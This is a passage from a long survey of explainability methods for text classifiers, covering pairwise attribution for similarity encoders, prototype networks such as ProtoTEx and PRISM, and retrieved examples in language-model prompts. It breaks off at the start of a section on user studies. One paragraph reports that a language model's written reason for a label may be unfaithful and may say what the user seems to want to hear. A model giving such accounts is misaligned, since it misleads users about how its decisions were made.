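Ordinary saliency scores are not suited to explaining similarity, because similarity depends on an interaction between two inputs (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). How much "superb" contributes depends on whether the other text contains something like "brilliant", so each score has to belong to a pair of words.

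*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients to paired encoders. The method gives every pair of words a score, and the scores add up to the similarity. In one example, it correctly links "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

To make the scores add up exactly, Möller and colleagues had to alter and fine-tune the encoder. They shifted its embeddings so that a text of padding markers has an embedding of zero, and replaced cosine similarity with the dot product. The best model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, where 100 is perfect. Opitz and colleagues report that a later, approximate version works on unmodified encoders.

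A few word pairs are often not enough to explain a similarity. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the 5% of word pairs with the largest scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Negative scores among the remaining pairs can cancel much of what the top pairs contribute. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all pairs, which is far too many to show a user.

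The method also cannot easily attribute similarity to the words themselves. For the best model, 50 steps were enough to divide the similarity accurately among the vectors at the ninth layer, but even 2,500 steps were too few for the earliest layers. By the ninth layer, the encoder has already mixed information from different words, so a score for "superb" may partly reflect its context, as with attention heatmaps.

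*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) uses BiLRP, a version of LRP for pairs of inputs. The paper tests it on a task with a known answer, similar to planting a shortcut, by training BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share. A good explanation should highlight exactly the matching nouns. Agreement with the correct pairs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives and 0.67 for comparing the words' final vectors. This shows that BiLRP can find simple word matches, but not how well it handles a similarity that depends on a whole clause.

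On ordinary sentence pairs, BiLRP showed that encoders not trained on similarity often relied on identical words in both sentences. For BERT with its word vectors averaged, the strongest match was between the end-of-sentence markers, which carry no meaning of their own. An encoder that matches identical words could well retrieve reviews because they share "7/10".

Explaining one pair of sentences with 768-number embeddings took about two minutes on a GPU with 12 GB of memory, because BiLRP makes a backward pass for each number in each embedding. Explaining five neighbours would therefore take about ten minutes. But the calculation splits into one part per text, so a developer could compute and store the parts for the training texts in advance.

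Word-pair explanations are also hard to display for long texts. Two IMDB reviews of 190 words each form 36,100 word pairs, and Halder and colleagues' vote on IMDB uses 21 neighbours. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which applies BiLRP to images, adds up the scores of pixel pairs by patch and leaves out those near zero. Doing the same by sentence would shorten the output but might hide a match as small as "7/10".

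An explanation of one similarity can also be misleading about a vote. The word "film" may bring a review closer to positive and negative texts alike, and so hardly affect the label. A developer should therefore subtract the scores for the closest opposing text, as the formula for g requires. If "7/10" contributes strongly to the similarity with p but not with n, the developer has good reason to suspect that it influenced the label.

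### Explaining a similarity by analogy

*Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) explains the similarity of two texts by showing other pairs that are about as similar and seem to be related in the same way. In one example, an encoder placed "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" at a distance of 0.38. The first analogy retrieved was a pair about a man playing a keyboard and a guy playing hackysack, at a distance of 0.40. This suggests that the shared activity of playing affects the encoder's distances more than what is being played.

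The search favours pairs that differ from one another, to eliminate irrelevant similarities. In the film example, analogies in which the reviews share a rating but differ in tone and subject would point towards the string. The reader still has to work out what the pairs have in common, which was the original difficulty with the neighbours.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also fitted a simple distance formula around each pair of texts, with separate terms for replacing one word with another. They tested how well the formula for one pair predicted the encoder's distance for a similar pair. The average error was 0.245 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.462 for LIME. Allowing for interactions between words helps, but an error of 0.245 is still large, since their user study counted any distance up to 0.25 as "similar".

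### The regress and a partial reply

Explaining a vote in terms of words therefore requires a post-hoc method, with its weaknesses. The result may depend on a reference input, the rules for passing relevance back, or what replaces a deleted word. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no existing method is sure to be faithful. Someone who only wants to know which words mattered gains little from the vote, and may need more computation to find out. A gradient score for a softmax classifier takes one backward pass, while BiLRP takes 1,536 for a single neighbour.

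One reply is that nearest-neighbour voting needs a post-hoc explanation only for the similarity step. If BiLRP attributes the similarity to "superb" when the encoder matched "7/10", the three listed reviews and their labels still fully explain the vote. With a softmax classifier, a wrong highlight leaves the user with no correct explanation of the label.

Claims about similarity are also fairly easy to test, because they imply how the review's distance to every text in the index should change when words are removed. If "7/10" brought the neighbours close, deleting it should move the review away from stored texts with that rating and towards similar texts without one. A single new search would show whether this happens, though if the deletion has no effect, that might only mean the praise was enough by itself to keep the neighbours close.

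The reply is weaker for an encoder trained on the task's labels, like Halder and colleagues', than for a general-purpose one, because the unexplained similarity step then usually determines the vote. But a general-purpose encoder's measure of similarity may suit the task badly. Opitz and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that such encoders are not sensitive enough to negation, including one in which most retrieval models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation.

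Some evidence suggests that neighbours and highlights work better together than highlights alone. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found that methods combining influential training texts with word scores generally placed the rating among the five most important words for an IMDB review more often than word scores alone did. The experimenters knew which shortcut to look for, but a user who doesn't is more likely to notice it when "7/10" is highlighted in several neighbours at once than in a single review.

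Designers can also build part of the explanation into the similarity measure. Opitz and colleagues describe S3BERT, an encoder that divides its embedding into parts for aspects of meaning such as negation, number and focus. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, and a user can see that the shared concepts raised the score while the different numbers lowered it. A vote over such embeddings could show the aspects in which each neighbour resembled the input. However, the values within each part are still unreadable, and one part has no assigned aspect, so a match on "7/10" could go unexplained there.

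## Learned prototypes in place of stored texts

A prototype network compares each input with a small set of learned vectors, each standing for a group of similar training texts. With only twenty vectors, a developer could look through all of them before deploying the classifier, whereas a nearest-neighbour vote can bring up training texts that nobody has looked at before. But because a prototype is not a text, someone has to decide how to show it to a reader.

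### Detecting propaganda with twenty prototypes

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoTEx*, trained a prototype network to recognise propaganda in news articles. Their data contain 21,230 sentences, of which 35.2% use techniques such as exaggeration or loaded language. The encoder, BART, gives each sentence an embedding x. The network measures the squared distance from x to each of 20 prototypes, rescales the distances, and passes them to a linear layer:

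dⱼ = ‖x − pⱼ‖²

s(c) = Σ w(c, j) (dⱼ − m) / r, summed over all prototypes j

Here pⱼ is prototype j, w(c, j) is its weight for label c, and m and r are the mean and standard deviation of the sentence's 20 distances. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Das and colleagues left out the constant that a linear layer usually adds, so the label depends on the sentence only through these distances.

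Training also has to keep the prototypes close to real texts. Two extra losses do this:

L₁ = squared distance from a prototype to the nearest training text, averaged over the prototypes

L₂ = squared distance from a training text to the nearest prototype, averaged over the texts

Nineteen of the prototypes represent propaganda. The remaining one, the negative prototype, represents all other sentences, which have little in common except the absence of propaganda. The table gives the F1 score for the propaganda label and the average F1 across both labels.

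| Classifier | F1, propaganda | F1, average |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| BERT-large with a linear layer | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large with a linear layer | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote on BART-large embeddings | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Prototypes, no negative prototype | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Prototypes, distances not rescaled | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Prototypes, full version | 0.64 | 0.75 |

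The full version did as well as BART without prototypes and slightly better than BERT. The nearest-neighbour vote did much worse, but this may be due more to its embeddings than to the voting. Su and colleagues lost little accuracy when they added a vote to a network already trained on the task.

### How much each prototype contributes

A made-up sentence shows how the sum works. Suppose the network has two propaganda prototypes and the negative one:

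| Prototype | Squared distance | Rescaled distance | Weight for propaganda | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda A | 1 | −1.11 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| Propaganda B | 4 | −0.20 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Negative | 9 | 1.31 | 0.3 | 0.39 |

The sentence scores 0.99 for propaganda, and about 40% of that score comes from its large distance to the negative prototype. To find texts for an explanation, Das and colleagues rank the prototypes by how close they are to the input. This ranking puts the negative prototype last, even though it contributes far more to the score than prototype B does.

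The contributions are exact, but they are not the only way to divide up the score. Every squared distance contains the term ‖x‖², which cancels when the network subtracts the mean. With two labels, the prediction therefore depends only on the sign of

v · x + constant, where v = −2 Σ (wⱼ − w̄) pⱼ

Here wⱼ is prototype j's weight for propaganda minus its weight for the other label, and w̄ is the average of these differences. A softmax classifier draws the same kind of boundary, using one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers.

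Different sets of prototypes can produce the same boundary. Two propaganda prototypes with equal weights at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) could move to (0, 1) and (0, −1) without changing any sentence's label, because the sum of a sentence's squared distances to the pair would stay the same. The training texts nearest to the prototypes might then be completely different. The losses L₁ and L₂ do make some positions more likely than others.

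### The displayed texts do not decide

One test sentence described a scandal that had "set off a feeding frenzy" among internet sleuths. The network correctly labelled it as propaganda. One of the training sentences shown as an explanation said that Trump and others see an investigation as "a witch hunt". A reader can guess that the loaded phrases make the sentences similar, but the network does not highlight them.

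Das and colleagues call such explanations faithful by design because the prototypes feed directly into the prediction. That holds for the prototypes, but the displayed sentences are not used to compute the label. If someone removed the "witch hunt" sentence from the stored training texts, the prototype and the label would not change, and the program would display the next closest sentence instead. In a nearest-neighbour vote, by contrast, removing a neighbour takes away one of the votes that decide the label.

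The "witch hunt" sentence helped shape the prototypes and the encoder during training, but so did thousands of other sentences. The losses also do not require a prototype to coincide with a text, so it can lie between several texts that differ in ways a reader would consider important.

The displayed texts can also fail to distinguish between prototypes. Das and colleagues retrieved the five training texts nearest to each of the 20 prototypes, for a possible total of 100 different texts. Without rescaled distances they found only 17, so prototypes with different weights often shared the same texts. Rescaling raised the number to 88.

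*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adds another step between the prototype and the reader. Its classifier splits a review such as "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" into parts and matches each part to a prototype. The program then retrieves the training fragments closest to each prototype, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises what they have in common. A summary is easier to read than a list of fragments, but it can misdescribe them, and the fragments themselves only approximate the prototype.

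Nareti and colleagues call their model "semi-interpretable", meaning that its prototype-based explanations are faithful but it still relies on parts that people can't inspect directly, such as embeddings and attention. The term also fits ProtoTEx and a nearest-neighbour vote on BERT embeddings.

### Stored texts inside a trainable network

A network can learn how much each stored text should count without replacing the texts with prototypes. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, call their version NN-kNN. Each stored text, or case, has a learned radius bᵢ and a learned weight vᵢ, and the network computes

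aᵢ = σ*(bᵢ − D(x, i))

s(c) = Σ vᵢ aᵢ, summed over the cases i with label c

Here D is a distance in which some features can count more than others, and σ* is a smooth step from 0 to 1. A case identical to the input gets an activation aᵢ near 1, while a case farther away than its radius gets one near 0. The model predicts the label with the highest score. Unlike an ordinary vote, this calculation has useful gradients, so training can adjust the radii, weights and distances together with the encoder.

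NN-kNN uses the radius in place of a fixed k. Ordinary k-nearest-neighbour voting always uses k neighbours, even when the input is unlike anything in the index. In NN-kNN, such an input activates hardly any cases, so a reader could see that the prediction has little support.

Ye and colleagues tested the method with a BiLSTM encoder on film-review sentences from SST-2 and SST-5, which has five labels from very negative to very positive. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

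| Model | SST-5 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with an ordinary output layer | 37.6 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary vote on the trained BiLSTM's embeddings | 35.2 | 78.2 |
| NN-kNN on the trained BiLSTM's embeddings | 36.3 | 78.5 |
| NN-kNN and BiLSTM trained together | 36.8 | 76.3 |

The differences are small, and no method was best on both datasets. Ye and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test sentences no longer improved, so all the figures may be slightly too high. The learned radii and weights gave no clear advantage over counting neighbours, at least for language.

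Ye and colleagues contrast their explanations with post-hoc examples because the activated cases "directly lead to the prediction". The network compares each input with 500 sampled cases, which together do lead to the prediction, but each printed explanation shows only two. For "I loved looking at this movie", the network correctly predicted "positive". The two most activated cases were "I loved this film", labelled "very positive", and a sentence labelled "negative". Neither had the predicted label, so cases not shown to the reader must have determined the result. The same is true of another of the three published examples.

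The printed activations also leave out the learned case weights, so a reader can't add up the scores. A complete explanation would list every case with a noticeable activation, along with its weight and label. Ye and colleagues plan a formal evaluation of interpretability.

### Prototypes in a language model

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies prototypes to models that predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its PRISM models have up to 1.6 billion parameters. When such a model is used as a classifier, the label is the next token it predicts, so an explanation of that token also explains the label.

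PRISM changes only the last step. The transformer produces a hidden state z, and the model computes its cosine similarity to each of thousands of prototypes. It sets negative similarities to zero, keeps the k largest as activations aᵢ, and splits the hidden state into two parts:

ẑ = Σ aᵢ pᵢ, summed over the k active prototypes

r = z − ẑ

The ordinary output matrix W then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and because this step is linear, the scores split in the same way:

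Wz = Σ aᵢ (W pᵢ) + W r

Each prototype favours a fixed list of tokens, given by W pᵢ, and its activation determines how strongly it favours them in a particular text. Activations are never negative, so a text's dissimilarity to a prototype can't count as evidence, whereas it did with ProtoTEx's negative prototype. The residual vector r is the part of the hidden state that the active prototypes leave out.

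Ley and colleagues show a small PRISM model continuing a children's story in which Timmy learns that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little". One prototype favoured "bit", as in "a little bit", another favoured "help" and "work", and a third favoured "love" and "kindness". The display shows four prototypes individually and combines the other twelve with the residual.

The training objective favours prototypes that are close to the hidden states of real training passages, so those passages can be used to illustrate them. Some image classifiers move each prototype onto the nearest training item, so that the prototype and the displayed item are the same point. Ley and colleagues decided against this because a single passage has only one next token, while a prototype should represent a range of plausible ones. In PRISM, as in ProtoTEx, the vector that contributes to the prediction therefore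 differs from the representations of the texts that illustrate it.

They compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same design, trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent, and perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

| Parameters and training data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
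|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23 | 42.91 | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20 | 44.88 | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35 | 45.22 | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89 | 48.95 | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.67 | 47.32 | 15.50 | 17.90 |

PRISM's average accuracy was always within 2.5 points of the ordinary model's. This gap understates the loss in performance, because random guessing would score about 36% on these benchmarks. Perplexity was 5% to 15% higher in every comparison. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion training tokens to match the accuracy the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. PRISM adds little computation, however, and the largest model trained at 97% of the ordinary speed.

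### What the residual can hide

Suppose a PRISM model labels two film reviews, and the only active prototype for both is at (1, 0). The training passages nearest to this prototype praise film endings. Each hidden state is a two-dimensional vector of length one, and the output weights for "positive" minus those for "negative" are (1, −2).

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.60, 0.80) |
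| Prototype's activation | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Residual | (0, 0.28) | (0, 0.80) |
| Prototype's contribution to "positive" | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Residual's contribution to "positive" | −0.56 | −1.60 |
| Total | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Label | positive | negative |

For review A, the passages about good endings are a reasonable explanation. For review B, the explanation would show the same passages, but the negative label comes from the residual, which has no name or associated passages. The formula still adds up exactly, but the reader learns nothing about why the model predicted "negative".

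Even for review A, the residual cancels more than half of the prototype's contribution, although it accounts for only 8% of the hidden state's squared length. A small residual can still matter if the output weights are sensitive to its direction. The low reconstruction errors that Ley and colleagues report for their large models (0.06 to 0.09) therefore don't show how much the predictions depend on the residual.

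A better test is to remove each part and measure how much the loss rises. In a small model trained on children's stories, with 16 active prototypes, removing the prototypes raised the loss from 1.25 to 9.33, while removing the residual raised it to 1.89. The model clearly depends much more on the prototypes, but the residual still contributes substantially, since removing it raised perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6.

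The residual also matters more when the reader has fewer prototypes to look at. Removing it raised the loss by 0.95 with eight active prototypes and by 0.20 with 64. Showing fewer prototypes therefore leaves more of the prediction unexplained, as showing fewer neighbours does in a vote.

These figures are averages, and a single prediction can depend much more on the residual. With PRISM, readers can see when this happens because a program can print the residual's contribution next to those of the prototypes. Ley and colleagues say that the residual exposes the signal the prototypes do not explain, and that when it dominates, the model is relying on information outside the prototypes. If a system showed only the prototypes, readers would lack the number they most need to judge the explanation.

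Ley and colleagues also changed the model's output through its prototypes. Of the 16,384 prototypes, they found 86 that favoured sexual vocabulary and suppressed them while the model wrote 50,000 texts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while text quality hardly changed. This shows that the prototypes affect the output. But the intervention subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which pushes the model away from sexual words instead of just removing the prototype's effect, so we can't tell from this result how much of the original behaviour came from those 86 prototypes.

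Like a nearest-neighbour vote, the explanation begins only at the last layer, a limitation Ley and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore does not show which words in the review activated the prototypes.

### Named concepts and a residual at eight billion parameters

Three of the four people who wrote *Prototype Language Models* work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. It also built the eight-billion-parameter model that came within about 10% of the benchmark results of models trained with far more computation. This model, Steerling-8B, uses named concepts instead of prototypes. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, a layer before the output matrix splits the hidden state into three parts:

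h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts have labels, which an automatic system assigned to the training texts. The unknown concepts are learned directions without labels. As in PRISM, each token's score is exactly the sum of the parts' contributions. The layer makes up 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues found that the layer imposed a small penalty, which stayed the same across training runs spanning three orders of magnitude of computation.

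The unknown concepts have the same drawback for a reader as the residual, because they contribute to the prediction but have no description. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) makes this point about classifiers that add unlabelled activations to named concepts, and calls such additions a direct route for task information to bypass the named concepts. A high share for "concepts" is therefore informative only if known and unknown concepts are counted separately.

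Leaving out the residual makes the concepts account for the whole prediction by construction, but it can reduce accuracy. When Madsen and colleagues left it out in one training experiment, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark with four possible answers per question, fell from 0.36 to about 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. They keep the residual but randomly switch it off during training so that the model relies on it less, and they require explanations to include its size.

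Steerling-8B can also show training texts that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues state that this search finds similar texts and does not identify what caused the output. The stored vectors come from a separate network, the encoder that labelled the training texts. The retrieved texts are therefore post-hoc illustrations, even though the concept contributions are ante-hoc.

Nearly all the evidence about Steerling-8B comes from its makers, Guide Labs. Their release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), describes the model as the first that can trace any token to its input, to understandable concepts and to training data. A short, sceptical LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, responds to the announcement without testing the model. Its author worries that training the concept activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts did not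 cause its decisions.

Taken literally, the worry does not apply to the last step, because changing a concept's activation necessarily changes the token scores. But training could still produce a concept that encodes more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's reported contribution would be correct, but a reader would still believe that only sport had mattered.

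## Retrieved examples in a language model's prompt

Many developers now classify texts without training a classifier. A program searches an index for texts similar to the input, puts them in a prompt with their labels, and asks a large language model to label the input. Researchers call this in-context learning with retrieved examples. The model's weights stay the same, so the examples affect only the current prediction. *Learn to Select* (2025) lists nearest-neighbour retrieval among the widely used ways of choosing examples for text classification.

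The search works as it does for a nearest-neighbour vote, but the last step is different. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives the prediction as

ŷ(x) = the label y for which P(y | (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), x) is largest

Here P is the probability the language model assigns to label y when the prompt contains the k examples and the new text x. A vote counts the labels y₁ to yₖ. For the language model, these labels are only part of the input, and it can choose a label that none of the examples has. Suppose the review "Slow start, but the last hour is superb" retrieves three negative reviews. A vote must return "negative", but a language model can return "positive" because it learned during training how people use "superb".

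### The same eight neighbours for a vote and a model

*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on 19 tabular datasets, including patients' measurements and customers' records, so the results may not carry over to text. For each test row, a program found the eight most similar training rows. One predictor took a vote among these rows, giving closer ones more weight. The others were four open-weight language models, which received the same rows as text, nearest first, but without the distances.

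Wang and colleagues report how often only the model was right and how often only the vote was right. On the 13 datasets with two labels, these rates add up to how often the model and the vote disagreed. All figures are percentages.

| Predictor | Accuracy, all datasets | Disagreement with the vote, two-label datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 85.50 | – |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.26 | 7.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83.57 | 10.1 |
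| Qwen3-32B | 83.55 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.97 | 12.9 |

The models therefore agreed with the vote on 87% to 93% of rows on average, but agreement varied widely between datasets. Gemma3-27B disagreed with the vote for about 1% of machines in an equipment-failure dataset and for 23% of patients in a diabetes dataset.

The models were most useful when the neighbours' labels were split. When only four of the eight neighbours shared the most common label, three of the four models were more accurate than the vote, with Gemma3-27B ahead by 3.6 percentage points. When five to seven neighbours shared a label, all four models were less accurate than the vote, and Qwen3-8B was 9.9 points behind when five did. When all eight agreed, the accuracies were nearly equal. A language model may overrule a clear majority, and in these experiments doing so reduced accuracy on balance.

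The models' performance relative to the vote also depended on how close the neighbours were. When the neighbours were evenly split, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 8.1 points in the closest fifth of cases, but all four models did worse than the vote in the most distant fifth.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the search by writing each row out as text and retrieving neighbours with a text-embedding model. Accuracy fell from 85.75% to 69.89% for the vote, from 84.19% to 68.51% for Gemma3-12B, and from 82.59% to 58.39% for Qwen3-8B. The method of choosing neighbours therefore mattered much more than whether a vote or a model used them. These rows are not ordinary texts, though, and a text encoder may be poor at placing rows with similar numbers close together.

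The model is sometimes more accurate than the vote. In *TaskVICL* (2026), which used images, a model given four retrieved examples was more accurate than a vote over the same four on every dataset.

### Six text datasets

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) made a similar comparison on text. They retrieved examples with Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose encoder, and compared three language models given those examples with two votes over the same examples, one unweighted and one weighted by similarity. The table gives accuracy with ten examples. Kappa measures how often GPT-4o-mini and the unweighted vote chose the same label, where 1 means always and 0 means no more often than chance.

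| Dataset | Unweighted vote | Weighted vote | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| News Category, topics | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| AuTexTification, human or machine writing | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Implicit Prompts, offensive or not | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| SST-2, film sentiment | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| SemEval-2019, social media posts | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

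On AG News, GPT-4o-mini behaved much like a nearest-neighbour vote. On AuTexTification, it was about as accurate as the vote but agreed with it barely more often than chance, so two classifiers with similar accuracy may use the examples differently. Weighting the vote made little difference, even when Narnoli and Surdeanu also put the similarity scores in the prompt.

The gap on SST-2 probably arises because Sentence-BERT retrieves sentences on similar subjects, regardless of their sentiment. GPT-4o-mini hardly needed the retrieved sentences, since it reached 0.92 with a single example.

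For 26% of the SST-2 sentences, all ten retrieved examples had the same label. GPT-4o-mini still chose the other label for about one in eight of these sentences (about 29). A user who saw ten positive examples next to a negative label would learn nothing about why the model chose it. On AG News, the model chose a different label in only 0.6% of the cases where all the examples agreed.

Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that language models follow relevant examples and otherwise fall back on what they learned in training. Agreement with the vote tended to be higher on datasets where a person had judged more of the examples relevant, but six datasets are few for such a comparison. Implicit Prompts doesn't fit this pattern well, since the person judged 76% of its examples relevant and kappa on the same sample was only 0.39.

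In a more direct test, each model labelled 50 texts per dataset twice, once with no examples and once with ten poor ones. If models ignore poor examples, the two sets of labels should match. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.98 on News Category but 0.13 on SemEval-2019. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe the agreement as substantial or better in the vast majority of cases, but only seven of the 18 kappa values are above 0.6. Models sometimes fall back on prior knowledge, but poor examples can also change their answers.

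### Changing the labels in the prompt

Changing the examples' labels but not their texts can show whether the labels matter. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) uses this test on examples sampled from the dataset, not retrieved by similarity. With eight correctly labelled SST-2 examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 92.5%, and 89.8% of its predictions were the same as without any examples.

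Accuracy fell to 47.4% when every example's label was reversed. A vote would have reversed all its predictions, apart from ties, but Llama followed the reversed labels only about half the time. So the labels can affect the output, but this was hard to see when they were correct because they mostly matched the answer the model would have given anyway.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested retrieved examples on political texts. They gave the language model Mistral written definitions of the labels, then added similar labelled texts. Twenty examples raised the F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774 on reports of political violence in Pakistan, and eight raised it from 0.404 to 0.551 on sentences from party platforms. A plain vote over the same examples' labels achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement from retrieval on these two tasks, so the labels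 alone provided most of the benefit.

Mishra and colleagues then swapped two labels among the retrieved examples and kept the texts and their order the same. Predictions moved towards the swapped labels. Including the written definitions weakened this effect but did not remove it.

The definitions had limited influence. When Mishra and colleagues moved each definition to a different label and gave no examples, Mistral followed the new definitions for 11% of protest reports and kept to the original labels for 56%. Showing users the written definitions as the rule the model had applied would therefore be misleading.

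### When a model reads too much into a question

El Assadi and colleagues compared embedding models with language models and found that nearest-neighbour classification did better on both accuracy and cost. They also looked at individual errors. In one example, a bank customer asked, "How do I locate my card?" The dataset's label is "card arrival", which covers questions about cards in the post. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted "lost or stolen card", reasoning that someone who needs to locate a card has misplaced it. The nearest-neighbour classifier matched the question to labelled ones such as "Where is my card?" and predicted "card arrival".

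Gemini's interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow the dataset's convention. The neighbours' labels show such conventions without anyone writing them down. On the bank's 77 labels, the best embedding model reached 91.6% and Gemini 85.0%. On sorting requests to a voice assistant, the figures were 93.0% and 79.4%.

El Assadi and colleagues did not count how many errors came from over-interpretation. Retrieved examples might have corrected the card error, since Gemini had been given no labelled questions, but a few examples can also lower accuracy. When the prompt for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash included five examples for the bank's 77 labels, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 16.5%.

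### What the displayed examples can claim

Deep k-nearest neighbours showed that the same retrieved texts can either decide a label or only illustrate it. Examples in a prompt fall between these two roles because they are part of the input and can change the predicted label, but their own labels do not determine it. A system that displays them gives an ante-hoc account of what it retrieved and put in the prompt. The claim that the model chose the label because of these examples is post-hoc and needs a test. PRISM divides each token's score among its prototypes and a residual, but an ordinary language model provides no such breakdown for the examples in its prompt.

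A developer can test the claim by running the model again without the examples and with their labels reversed. For a review that the model labels positive when it has the original examples, the results might be:

| Without examples | With labels reversed | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Neither the examples nor their labels were needed |
| positive | negative | The labels can change the answer, but the model would have given it anyway |
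| negative | negative | The answer depended on the examples and their labels |
| negative | positive | The examples changed the answer, but probably not through their labels |

Only the third result supports the way most people would read the display. Even then, the developer would have to remove examples one at a time to find out which mattered. A model's output can also depend on the order of the examples or the wording of the prompt, and a list of neighbours does not explain these effects.

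If the neighbours must be the reason for the label, nearest-neighbour voting is the safer choice. On AG News, voting would have been about one percentage point less accurate than GPT-4o-mini. On SST-2, voting with Sentence-BERT would have been 20 points less accurate, though an encoder trained for the task could reduce the gap.

### The model's own written reason

A language model can also write a reason for its label, as Gemini did for the question about the card. Such a reason is easy to read and often plausible, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives grounds to doubt that it is faithful. The model generates the reason the same way it generates the label, without access to a record of how it chose the label. It may also write what the user seems to want to hear.

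*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they had its written explanations. This is evidence that the explanations are related to how the models decide, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) checks whether the concepts named in a reason matter inside the model. In an AG News example, the reason mentioned a sport event and an athletic competition, and both concepts were important for the prediction. In an example from a collection of contract clauses, only two of the three concepts named were important. This check can detect an irrelevant concept in a reason, but not an important one that the reason leaves out.

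*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares a language model's written reasons with the words that a simple linear classifier treats as evidence for or against a label. Reasons for correct and incorrect predictions differed systematically in the evidence they cited. This difference might help users spot errors, but the comparison does not test faithfulness, because the language model may not use the same evidence as the linear classifier.

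When the prompt contains retrieved examples, the model's written reason for a label may refer to them, for instance by stating that the new review resembles the second example. A developer can remove that example and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the example was not necessary for it, even if the written reason describes the example as decisive.

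## Whether people decide better with highlighted words or with similar examples

Most people who use a classifier's predictions can't check an explanation as a developer can, by deleting a word or an example and running the model again. They read the explanation and then accept or reject the label, so only experiments with people can show whether explanations help them.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they catch its errors, and whether they like the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from asking people to predict what an AI system would do did not carry over to real decisions they made with its help. People's opinions of the system did not predict how well they decided either.

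### Biographies and incomes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compares the two formats in the most detail. Half of its 26 participants read online biographies and judged which of five occupations each person had. The other half read a table of facts about a person, such as age and education, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000.

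Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with a model's prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME scores, shown as coloured words in the biographies and as bars next to the facts about income. For the other eight, it was the two most similar training items, each with its true label and the model's predicted label.

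The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The biography model used a bag of words and was correct on 75.4% of new biographies, while the income model was correct on 80.8% of new profiles. Chen and colleagues chose cases with more errors than usual, so the model was right in five of every eight. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Biographies | Incomes |
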